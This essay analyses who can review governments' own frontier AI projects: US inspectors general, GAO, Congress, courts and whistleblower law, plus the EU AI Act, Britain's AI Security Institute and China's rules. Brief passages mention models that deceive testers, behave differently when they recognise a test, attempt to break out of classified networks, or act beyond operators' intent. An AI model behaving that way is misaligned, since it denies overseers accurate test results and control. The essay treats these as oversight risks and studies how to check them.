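In 2020, the Pentagon's inspector general found that military offices and contractors had not consistently protected the data they used in AI projects. In December 2025, a month after the Genesis Mission began, the Department of Energy's inspector general reported that the department had no overall framework for governing AI and cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk. In the same report, the inspector general warned that recent workforce changes could leave the department short of specialists (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, 2025).

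These are useful findings about management, but they don't show what any model can do. Most of an inspector general's staff are auditors and investigators. The office can hire outside experts, but those experts would need clearances, and the best candidates may already work for the companies involved.

#### The dismissals of January 2025

In his first term, Trump dismissed inspectors general, saying only that he had lost confidence in them. The law already required a president to give Congress 30 days' notice, and in 2022 Congress also required "detailed and case-specific reasons" (quoted in Law & Crime). On the fifth day of his second term, Trump fired 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice or the reasons. The inspectors general learned of it from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

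Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued, including Robert Storch of the Pentagon. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, Government Executive (2025) reported. She reasoned that the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The case continues over other remedies, and the plaintiffs have asked for back pay.

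Reyes's reasoning is sensible as far as it goes, but it means the notice rule did not keep the inspectors general in their jobs. Trump's dismissals included DOE's inspector general. More than a year later, an assistant inspector general for management was still performing the duties of the post, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). A temporary head can open an inquiry into the Genesis Mission but may be reluctant to confront the department's leaders.

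### The Government Accountability Office

GAO has much better protection. The president appoints its head, the comptroller general, with the Senate's consent and after a commission of congressional leaders has recommended candidates. The term is 15 years, and the president cannot end it early. (Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and an acting head took over.)

Agencies must give GAO the information it needs, and many GAO staff have clearances. GAO can sue an agency that refuses, but not over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president or the White House budget director can also block a suit by certifying that disclosure would substantially harm the government's work.

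The limits are tightest at the intelligence agencies. A 2011 directive from the director of national intelligence requires them to cooperate with GAO, but generally keeps GAO from reviewing intelligence collection, methods of analysis and counterintelligence operations. That restriction would cover an AI system that looks for patterns in intercepted messages.

GAO can examine more at the Pentagon. The 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were prototype agreements, a flexible type of contract that is exempt from many ordinary purchasing rules. The law generally requires such agreements worth more than $5 million to let GAO examine the company's relevant records. GAO could therefore look at both sides of the deal, which neither the Pentagon's testers nor the suppliers can easily do.

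GAO has so far mainly audited how agencies manage AI. In 2021, it published a framework for holding agencies accountable for their AI systems. In 2023, it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. Later that year, it reviewed 23 civilian agencies, including DOE, and found that 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries in their lists of AI uses. These errors matter because reviewers can't examine an AI system unless they know it exists. GAO does not seem to have published a safety review of the models in the Genesis Mission or on the Pentagon's classified networks.

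GAO cannot order an agency to stop anything. It does hear complaints from companies that lose competitions for government contracts, and a complaint usually pauses work on the contract. But GAO generally does not hear complaints about who won a prototype agreement.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The five-member Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board comes closest to reviewing what a government might do to its own citizens with AI. It checks whether counterterrorism programmes protect privacy and civil liberties, and it can see classified records. In a 2014 report, it concluded that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records had no sound legal basis and recommended ending it, which Congress did the next year.

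The board held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism in 2024, and its staff published a report on facial recognition at airports in 2025. It could examine whether an AI system that searches for terrorists treats Americans fairly, but its remit is too narrow to cover risks such as a model's ability to design a pathogen.

In January 2025, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, including Ed Felten, a computer scientist. The one remaining member could not make formal decisions alone. A judge ruled the removals unlawful that May, but an appeals court suspended his order. The law calls the board independent but doesn't expressly limit the president's power to dismiss its members.

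### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress did limit the president's power to remove members of some other boards. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, could be removed only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this rule in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. In March 2025, Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, because her service did not fit his priorities. The Court ruled for him, six to three, on June 29, 2026.

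In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts argues from the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one person. He reasons that the president needs subordinates because he cannot carry out every law alone, and that he must be able to remove them for voters to fairly hold him responsible for what they do. The FTC exercises executive power because it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to remove its members at will. The Court overruled any remaining part of *Humphrey's Executor* that conflicted with this.

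The opinion does not cover every federal office. Roberts accepted that Congress can create offices with no executive power, and cited an older case about powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that only help Congress to legislate. He also set aside the Federal Reserve, which has an unusual history. In a separate case, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Reserve governor, keep her job for now, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

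#### What this means for an AI board

A board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse designed, which could forbid a training run, would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could dismiss its members at will even if the statute protected them. Members of a board that only investigated government AI and reported to Congress might still be protected from dismissal, though the Supreme Court has not decided this. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is harder to classify because it only advises, but it advises the Energy Secretary.

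Congress can therefore probably give AI reviewers the power to stop work or protection from dismissal, but not both. It could try to make dismissal less useful by barring any large training run until a quorum of the board approves it. A president who fired the members would have nobody to approve the run until the Senate confirmed replacements. This is better than the nuclear arrangement, in which the plants keep operating while the board's seats are empty. The rule would not help against a president willing to ignore the law, and a court might decide that Congress was evading the ruling.

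Roberts's argument about blame is strong for ordinary government. If a board of unelected experts delayed a vital defence project and a rival country gained an advantage, voters would want someone to answer for it. But the argument depends on voters knowing what happened. If the president dismisses a reviewer over a secret finding about a secret model, the public has no basis for blaming or forgiving him. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor worried about agencies that Congress had built around nonpartisan expertise (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and an AI board would be such an agency.

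The ruling may also affect a board's engineers. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the Inquirer that the majority's language was exceptionally broad and made no exception for civil service protections. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* describes an appeal over two immigration judges that could have significant implications for federal workers. In October 2026, Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's claim that the president's constitutional powers override civil service law. *Judge* (Wagner, 2026) quotes his view that the claim would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system". Safety engineers in government therefore have some protection for now, but higher courts may disagree with Furman.

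### Congress

Members of Congress don't depend on the president for their jobs, and Congress has more power over a government project than any other outside body. Members can receive classified information without a security clearance, though their staff need one. In practice, the executive branch shares secrets committee by committee. The intelligence committees oversee spy agencies, and the armed services and appropriations committees oversee the Pentagon's secret programmes. For the most sensitive of these programmes, the Defense Secretary can limit reports to the chairs and senior minority members of the defence committees. A few busy politicians, perhaps with no technical adviser present, would then have to judge a frontier model's safety case.

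Congress had its own technical advisers until 1995, when it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment. GAO has since built up a science and technology team, which helps, but the team has many other subjects to cover.

A committee can do excellent work if it has enough time. Senate staff spent years going through more than six million pages of CIA records on the agency's torture of prisoners. During the investigation, CIA employees improperly searched the committee's computers. The committee published a long summary in 2014, more than five years after the torture programme had ended. A similar investigation of an AI project might be as thorough, but be published after several newer generations of models had replaced the ones it examined.

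Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses. If an official refuses to comply, Congress can hold the official in contempt, but it normally relies on the Justice Department to prosecute, and the department answers to the president. Congress can instead sue to enforce the subpoena, but that can take years. A House committee subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, in 2019, and he did not testify until 2021.

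#### Money

Control of funding is a stronger tool, because an agency cannot lawfully spend money that Congress has not provided. In 2003, Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme meant to find terrorists by searching large amounts of personal data. The case shows that Congress can stop a government computing project it considers dangerous. But a secret part of the same law let some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence, and journalists later reported that the work had moved to the National Security Agency.

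Most of the Genesis Mission's money comes from DOE's regular appropriations, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Congress could therefore bar DOE from spending money to connect AI agents to biology laboratories until an outside reviewer had examined the system. The companies' $2.4 billion in pledges weakens this control a little. If OpenAI donates computing power, DOE needs less money from Congress to run a model, although it still has to pay its scientists.

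#### The Congress elected in November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms (St. George, *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, 2026). From January they will be able to scrutinise the administration, challenge its nominees and block parts of its agenda (The Indian Express, *US midterm election results 2026*, 2026). The podcaster Rob Wiblin puts their totals at 250 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and Trump could veto any bill they passed. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

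Wiblin suggests that, despite the veto, Congress could pass measures that both parties like, attach others to bills the president can hardly refuse, question nominees, and hold hearings. He has private developers in mind, but the same methods would work for the government's own projects, perhaps better. The annual defence act already contains rules on the Pentagon's AI, so an outside review would be a natural addition. A committee could also demand the Energy Secretary's annual report on the Genesis Mission, which under the executive order goes only to the White House.

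Congress may not want to investigate these projects. Wiblin notes that four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development, but voters who distrust AI companies may be thinking about jobs or chatbots and know nothing about models built at national laboratories. Members with a national laboratory in their state also have a reason to protect its funding. Even so, a new majority that wants to investigate the president will have little reason to leave out his AI programmes.

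### Whistleblowers

All these bodies depend on someone telling them where to look. The law forbids managers to punish an employee for complaining to an inspector general, unless the employee knew the complaint was false or didn't care whether it was true. Most civilian federal workers are also protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Intelligence agency employees have separate, weaker protections.

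Employees of Pentagon and DOE contractors have similar protection when they report to Congress, an inspector general or GAO. The main contractor laws exclude work for the intelligence agencies, where other rules apply. None of these laws allows anyone to give secrets to a journalist. Hastings-Woodhouse's worry about the word "specific" applies here too, because an engineer who suspects a model of deceiving its testers may have only two odd results out of 500 as evidence.

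An AI company employee working on a classified intelligence system can take an "urgent concern" to the relevant inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies found a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not qualify. Congress received it only after a public fight. Trump fired the inspector general the following year.

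The engineer could also lose her security clearance, which would end her career in classified work. The law forbids revoking a clearance in retaliation, but since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, judges have been very reluctant to review decisions about who should hold one. The dissent channel in Hastings-Woodhouse's design would let her raise concerns inside the project, but she would still need someone outside it to report to if its leaders were the problem.

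A bill introduced in 2025 would protect AI company employees who report security weaknesses or serious dangers. Wiblin thinks protection for AI staff may have enough bipartisan support to override a veto. Congress could make the bill far more useful for secret projects by adopting the broader protection that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed and naming a technically competent office to receive reports.

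### Why courts rarely reach secret programmes

Federal judges are about as independent as American officials can be, but they can only decide cases that somebody brings, and the plaintiff must show a concrete injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a secret surveillance programme, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case because they could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their calls. Somebody who fears that a classified AI model might escape would find it even harder to show an injury.

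Courts also need a law to enforce, and no US statute generally requires a safety review of the government's own frontier models. The Genesis Mission's executive order rules out lawsuits over the order itself.

Secrecy can hinder even a plaintiff with a real injury. In 1948, a B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Air Force said that releasing it would endanger national security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted that claim without reading the report. The government later declassified the report, which described poor maintenance but revealed little about the equipment. A government could also cite national security to withhold a report on an AI accident because it was embarrassing, and a judge might never find out.

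In a 1981 case, campaigners wanted the US Navy to publish an environmental assessment of a site in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons. The Supreme Court held that the Navy did not have to publish one, because it could not reveal whether the weapons were there. The Court added that the courts could not examine whether the Navy had followed the assessment law internally.

Courts do better when a secret agency harms an identifiable person or company. A federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that intelligence officers the administration wanted to fire over temporary diversity work could appeal, according to Law & Crime's *'This is beside the point'*. Anthropic also got a full hearing over its designation as a supply chain risk. But these plaintiffs were defending their own jobs or business, and a court can reinstate an engineer without deciding whether her warning about the model was correct.

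### State laws and federal contractors

California, New York and Illinois cannot order the Pentagon or DOE to follow their laws. The Constitution bars states from regulating the federal government directly or treating its contractors worse than other businesses. In 2022, the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington state law because it singled out the federal government. The law had made it easier for federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation. A state law that applies equally to every company is more likely to be upheld.

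California's law requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. These duties still apply if a company also sells to the Pentagon, so its published framework and its tests of the original model remain covered. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and companies may redact material to protect national security. California might therefore learn that OpenAI had tested a model for hacking ability, but not how the military used a modified version. New York amended its law to follow California's closely, so it probably has much the same gap.

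The Illinois AI laws in force at the start of 2026 dealt with narrower subjects, such as employers' use of AI in hiring. They could affect how a contractor recruits engineers, but not the model it builds for the government. Any Illinois law on frontier safety would face the same federal limits.

Classification is a further barrier. If a model tried to break out of a classified network, a state might consider this an incident the company must report, but the company's staff could go to prison for giving the details to a state official who lacks a clearance.

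### The double black box

In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House national security lawyer, describes two black boxes that overseers face. The first is national security work, which the government keeps secret. The second is the AI itself, because even developers can't fully explain why many systems produce a particular answer. When an agency uses such a system in secret, overseers who gain access to it still have to work out how it reaches its answers.

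Ordinary checks on secret work rely on asking officials for their reasons. If an analyst recommends a strike, a lawyer or a senator can ask what evidence he used and whether he considered other explanations. If the recommendation came from a model, the analyst may only be able to say that the model has usually been right. Because officials inside the agency may not understand the model either, the agency could break the law or make a terrible mistake without anyone intending it. Deeks focuses on whether agencies act lawfully and competently and can justify their decisions. Loss of control is a somewhat different danger, but her argument applies to it as well, since behaviour that a model hides from its own operators will be even harder for Congress to detect.

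Deeks mostly wants to strengthen the existing checks. In a 2023 Lawfare article, she suggested regulating high-risk national security AI somewhat like covert action, which refers to secret operations abroad that the government does not intend to acknowledge. The president must approve each covert action in writing and normally inform the intelligence committees. A similar law for AI could make the president personally responsible for the most dangerous uses and ensure that someone outside the executive branch is told about them. In the book, she also looks to agencies' own lawyers and technical staff, the companies that supply the systems, and foreign allies to act as checks.

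One objection is that the covert action rules have a mixed record. Presidents have told only a few members of Congress about some programmes, and those members could not consult experts or warn the public. A committee that learns of an AI system after the president has approved it may only complain in private. Deeks's proposal would solve part of the secrecy problem, but the committee would need far more technical staff to respond effectively to a system that has already been approved.

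A military officer would object that the Pentagon might use hundreds of models and update them every month, and that no president could study each one. If the law covered only high-risk uses, agencies would have an incentive to describe their systems as routine. Congress could reduce this problem by defining some high-risk categories itself, such as any model that helps select human targets or can act on a network without approval, but it would have to revise the list often.

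Another objection is that AI is less opaque than Deeks fears. Nobody can fully explain a human analyst's brain, but a tester can run a model thousands of times and record every answer. This is a good argument about ordinary errors, and it suggests that overseers should ask for test results more often than explanations. The argument is weaker for models that can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

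The companies are also a doubtful check, as Anthropic's loss of its defence work showed. Deeks's proposals would probably improve review of the Pentagon's AI if Congress adopted them, mostly because outsiders would learn which dangerous systems existed. They would not give anyone outside the executive branch a new power to halt one, and Congress would still have to pass a law or withhold money to do so.

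### The six questions

1. **Who appoints the reviewers, and who can remove them?** The president appoints the inspectors general of the Pentagon and DOE with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss them. He also appoints the head of GAO but cannot dismiss that person. Voters choose members of Congress.
2. **Who pays them?** Congress funds all three, so an agency cannot simply cut off an investigator's money. In 2025, a House committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, but Congress did not adopt the cut.
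3. **What may they see?** Inspectors general can see nearly everything in their agencies, unless the Defense Secretary blocks an inquiry on security grounds. GAO has wide access at DOE and the Pentagon but little to core intelligence work. Congress can demand almost anything, though the executive branch may limit the most sensitive secrets to a few members or fight a subpoena for years.
4. **Do they have the expertise?** They know how to audit programmes and question officials. GAO has the strongest technical staff of the three, but none of them has a team comparable to CAISI's for testing frontier models.
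5. **Can they stop work?** Inspectors general and GAO can only recommend it. Congress can forbid a project or refuse to fund it, but it usually needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority to change the law. Refusing new money is easier, since either chamber can block a spending bill.
6. **Who learns their findings?** Inspectors general report to their agency's head and Congress, GAO reports to Congress, and both publish much of their unclassified work. Committees can keep secret findings to themselves. A member who reads them aloud in Congress is immune from prosecution for doing so, as Senator Mike Gravel was when he read from the Pentagon Papers in 1971, but the chamber can still punish its own members.

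## Europe, the United Kingdom and China

Other governments also fund AI that they may have to assess for safety. The European Commission is funding a frontier model and enforces the European Union's rules for such models. In Britain, the minister responsible for the government's AI testers also oversees its AI investment fund. In China, some of the ministries that promote AI helped write the country's AI safety rules. Much less information is public about China's arrangements than about those in Europe and Britain.

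### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's main law on AI, applies to public authorities as well as companies. But Article 2 excludes many of the government projects that would most need a safety review.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a company. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* adds that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. That may be right as a matter of legal authority, but international law does not provide for a laboratory to test models.

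The exclusion is broader than the word "exclusively" suggests. The same recital, as DATUREX reproduces it, puts a civilian system outside the Act whenever someone uses it for defence. If an army buys an ordinary chatbot, the seller must still follow the rules for the civilian product, but the Act does not govern what the army does with it. An article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which includes ordinary policing and stays within the Act. It adds that a future ruling might bring the exclusion into line with the EU courts' earlier cases.

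Paragraph 6 also excludes systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Paragraph 8 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except tests in real-world conditions. A European version of the Genesis Mission could probably rely on paragraph 6 for models that only scientists used.

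Paragraph 8 gives companies less freedom than it seems to. A company that plans to sell a very large general-purpose model must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass a certain size, even if training has not finished. But a government that trained a model for its own intelligence service would not have to notify the Commission, because it would not be putting the model on the market.

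### The Commission as funder and enforcer

The Commission spends heavily on computing. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. It also helps pay for the supercomputers of EuroHPC, a partnership between the EU, European governments and industry. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) found that the EU does not label AI spending consistently, so the total is hard to work out.

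Some of this computing power will go to a frontier model. In February 2026 the Commission opened a competition for a single project to train an open model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters. The winner receives up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a group led by the Italian company Domyn, to train a model that will cover all 24 official EU languages, MLex (2026) reported.

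The Commission may soon have to decide how strictly to treat this model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must then test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report accidents. A common estimate of the calculations is six times the number of parameters in use, multiplied by the number of tokens (small pieces of text) in the training data. With 15 trillion tokens, a model that used all 400 billion parameters would need:

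6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is well over the threshold. However, the Commission encourages a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. If this model used a tenth of them, the total would be 3.6 × 10^24, below the threshold. Open-source models below the threshold are also exempt from some of the ordinary documentation requirements. The Commission can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but this would impose expensive duties on the project it had picked to help Europe catch up.

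The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, would make the decision. The Commission says the office exists both to enforce the Act and to promote "the development and adoption of AI technologies in Europe". The office can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information and apply sanctions. It also runs an expert forum for the Frontier AI Initiative, which aims to make Europe more competitive, and will work on carrying out the experts' recommendations, according to the Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*. In 1954, the US Congress similarly gave the Atomic Energy Commission both regulatory and promotional duties, which it separated 20 years later.

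The Commission does not seem to have answered this objection directly. It presents the two jobs as parts of one policy, arguing that good rules make European AI trustworthy and so make people more willing to use it. This argument has some merit. A developer that wants a reputation for safety has a reason to welcome a strict regulator, and the Commission can learn about frontier models from the people it funds. It is also under less pressure than the Pentagon, because it is not building weapons. But the argument works best when safety and competitiveness require the same decision. If the AI Office found a serious danger in EUROPA's model a week before its release, it would have to choose between them.

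The Act does provide some outside scrutiny. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, although the Commission selects the panel. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, but a company that received a lenient decision would have no reason to. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the AI systems that EU institutions use themselves, as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms. The European Parliament and the member states appoint this official, who is therefore much more independent of the Commission than the AI Office is. The EU could also make the supervisor responsible for models the Commission funds, but it would have to hire people who can test them, because the supervisor's current staff mostly know about privacy. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence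 Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

### Britain's testers and investments

In 2023, Britain separated its assessment of frontier AI risks from its work to use and develop AI. A single taskforce had assessed those risks, looked for ways to use AI in public services and built up British AI capability. That November, the government turned the risk work into the AI Safety Institute and left the other two jobs with policy officials, according to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023). The institute stayed inside the same department. The Labour government that took office in 2024 planned a bill to make it an arm's-length body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, but has not made that change. In 2025, the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

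In July 2026, a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, close to his own staff. The Cabinet Office also houses a new AI Taskforce, whose job is to use AI to "transform public services and unlock growth", according to the UK Government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. UK AISI now has easier access to the prime minister, but so do the people trying to spread AI as fast as possible.

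Sovereign AI is a £500 million British government fund that operates like a venture capital firm. It buys shares in British start-ups and gives some of them up to a million hours of processor time each on public supercomputers, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. A million hours is roughly a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model in 2024, so the grants alone would not produce a leading general-purpose model. But the fund has invested in Ineffable Intelligence, which a former DeepMind researcher founded to develop new models, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*.

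UK AISI and Sovereign AI answer to the same minister, Kanishka Narayan. The UK Government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* lists UK AISI among his duties at the Cabinet Office and Sovereign AI among his duties at the business department. He also leads the AI Taskforce. If UK AISI staff found that an Ineffable model was dangerous, they would be reporting this to the minister whose fund owned part of the company.

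There is little sign so far that this arrangement has silenced UK AISI. In November 2026 it warned Burnham by letter, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He read parts of the letter aloud to senior MPs about two days after receiving it, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. But the warning was about the whole industry, which is mostly American, so a damaging report on a British company in which the government owns shares would be a harder test.

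ARIA, a government research funder that supports a good deal of AI work, has a problem similar to UK AISI's. In September, the MP Chi Onwurah complained that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, planned to stay on after taking a lobbying job at Anthropic. In her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether any conflict could be too serious to manage by having him sit out certain decisions.

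#### No power to inspect or stop

UK AISI has no statutory powers, so it can test only what developers choose to show it. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* called for a law to fill this and other gaps. The MPs would keep UK AISI as a source of expertise and create a separate regulator. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that the regulator could pause risky training, prohibit a release and require independent checks of a developer's safety claims. Ministers would set the acceptable level of risk.

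This division of labour makes sense for private developers, but for the government's own projects, ministers would be deciding how much risk they themselves could take. Parliament would also have to make clear that the law applied to those projects, because British statutes normally do not bind the government otherwise. In 2017 the Supreme Court held for this reason that the ban on smoking in enclosed workplaces did not bind state-run prisons.

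Ministers have promised less than the MPs want. In October Narayan said he would consider requiring reports of serious AI incidents, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The article quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who objected that he had proposed "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

UK AISI's published evaluations mostly cover companies' models. It is unclear whether the institute has privately tested an AI system for a British government department. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, officials have used frontier AI to find more than 400 flaws in public sector software, but those exercises tested the government's software, not the safety of its AI.

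Organisations that test AI models also need safety review. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that UK AISI had itself reported one of the summer's incidents in which an AI agent went beyond what its operators intended. UK AISI deserves credit for reporting it, but its work still involves giving difficult tasks to powerful models that sometimes misbehave, which makes it a government AI project with risks of its own.

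### How the Ministry of Defence reviews its AI

The UK Ministry of Defence mainly reviews its own AI projects. In 2022 it published five ethical principles for military AI, and in November 2024 it turned them into detailed internal rules called JSP 936. Each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for compliance. Project teams must assess a system's ethical risks and test it, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Military lawyers separately check whether each new weapon would break international law, as a protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. The ministry does not normally publish their conclusions.

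The MoD also has an AI ethics panel that includes outside experts, but a senior official chairs it and it can only advise. In 2023, a House of Lords committee asked the ministry to publish the panel's minutes and to let the panel examine how the armed forces apply the principles in practice.

The ministry has seen self-review fail before. In 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had written the aircraft's safety case, and the MoD had accepted it. In 2009, an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. The people involved had treated it as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for decades was safe. An AI safety case could fail in the same way if everyone involved expected it to pass.

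The MoD responded by creating a military aviation regulator, which became part of a wider Defence Safety Authority in 2015. The authority sits outside the commands it regulates and can order them to stop an unsafe activity. This is considerably better than having a project's managers check their own work. But the authority answers to the Defence Secretary, and its regulators specialise in areas such as aircraft, ships, explosives and nuclear safety. They would find it easier to examine AI that flies a drone than a chatbot that suggests targets.

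UK AISI could supply some of the missing knowledge. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, it partners with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the MoD's research arm. A partnership does not give UK AISI a right to inspect the ministry's systems, and it would need clearances and permission like any other outsider.

### What is known about China

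Chinese leaders steer AI through plans, money and access to computing power. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, told ministries and provinces to spread AI throughout the economy. A state-backed AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) had started earlier that year. The state's role varies from one developer to another. Local government funds have invested in Z.ai, one of the companies whose models CAISI has tested, while DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund. Not every leading Chinese laboratory is a government project, but any of them would find it hard to refuse a request from the Communist Party.

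The main civilian reviewer in China is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is also a Party office. In July 2023, the CAC and six other agencies issued interim rules for generative AI. The rules require companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. The six other agencies include those responsible for economic planning, science and industry, which also promote AI.

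A 2024 technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, including discrimination and content that violates "core socialist values". The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse. The developer can run the assessment itself or pay someone else to do it. Because the authorities can keep a service off the market, this is a stronger check before release than anything in US federal law. But it mostly concerns the content a model produces, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at breaking into computer systems.

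Article 2 of the interim rules exempts companies and research bodies that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A model that the government built for weapons design would presumably be exempt. Separate rules on research ethics, in force since December 2023, cover some work before release. Institutions doing sensitive research must set up ethics committees, and outside experts must re-examine certain projects, such as highly autonomous decision systems for use where people's safety is at stake. However, the institution appoints its own committee, and government departments organise the expert re-examination.

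Chinese researchers also study the dangers that most worry their Western counterparts. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own models, published a large set of tests in July 2025 covering risks including hacking, biological and chemical threats, deception and self-replication. It concluded that no model it tested had crossed its "red lines". The laboratory belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in 2025 as China's counterpart to bodies like UK AISI. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), who studied the association for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, found that it had so far mainly represented China in international discussions.

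There is very little public evidence about how China reviews the safety of its military AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices from the Chinese military and found that universities and fairly young private companies were winning work alongside the traditional state arms makers. The notices don't show who checks the products. Chinese diplomats have said that people should keep control of weapons, but that is a policy, not a review procedure. The People's Liberation Army may have careful safety reviewers, but public documents don't show who they are, what they can see or whether they can stop a project.

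### Could one country check another's project?

A foreign institute can test a model without permission if the developer has published its weights, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models. CAISI was probably more critical than a Chinese agency would have been, but its mission of helping American companies compete also gives it a reason to find fault. This kind of review can happen only after release, when it is too late to prevent copies from spreading.

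For other models, the foreign reviewer needs permission, and a government can obstruct access even when a private company owns the model. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. By October, after weeks of talks, Britain had regained access and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. UK AISI is probably the best-equipped foreign institute, and Britain is a close US ally. If the US government can interrupt UK AISI's access to commercial models, it can certainly deny it access to a model built for the Pentagon.

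Secrecy would not completely rule out a review by an ally. Britain and the United States have shared nuclear weapons secrets under a treaty since 1958, so they know how to clear each other's scientists. A British reviewer of an American project would not owe her job to the US president. But she would have to keep her findings secret from the public in both countries, and her government might not want to risk its access to American technology by objecting.

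Rivals would need a way to check a model without seeing it. Britain and Norway have worked on a similar problem in nuclear inspection. From 2007, they developed and practised methods for confirming that a country had dismantled a warhead without revealing its design. One of their tools, an information barrier, measures the radiation from a closed container and shows only a green or red light, depending on whether the contents match what the owner has declared.

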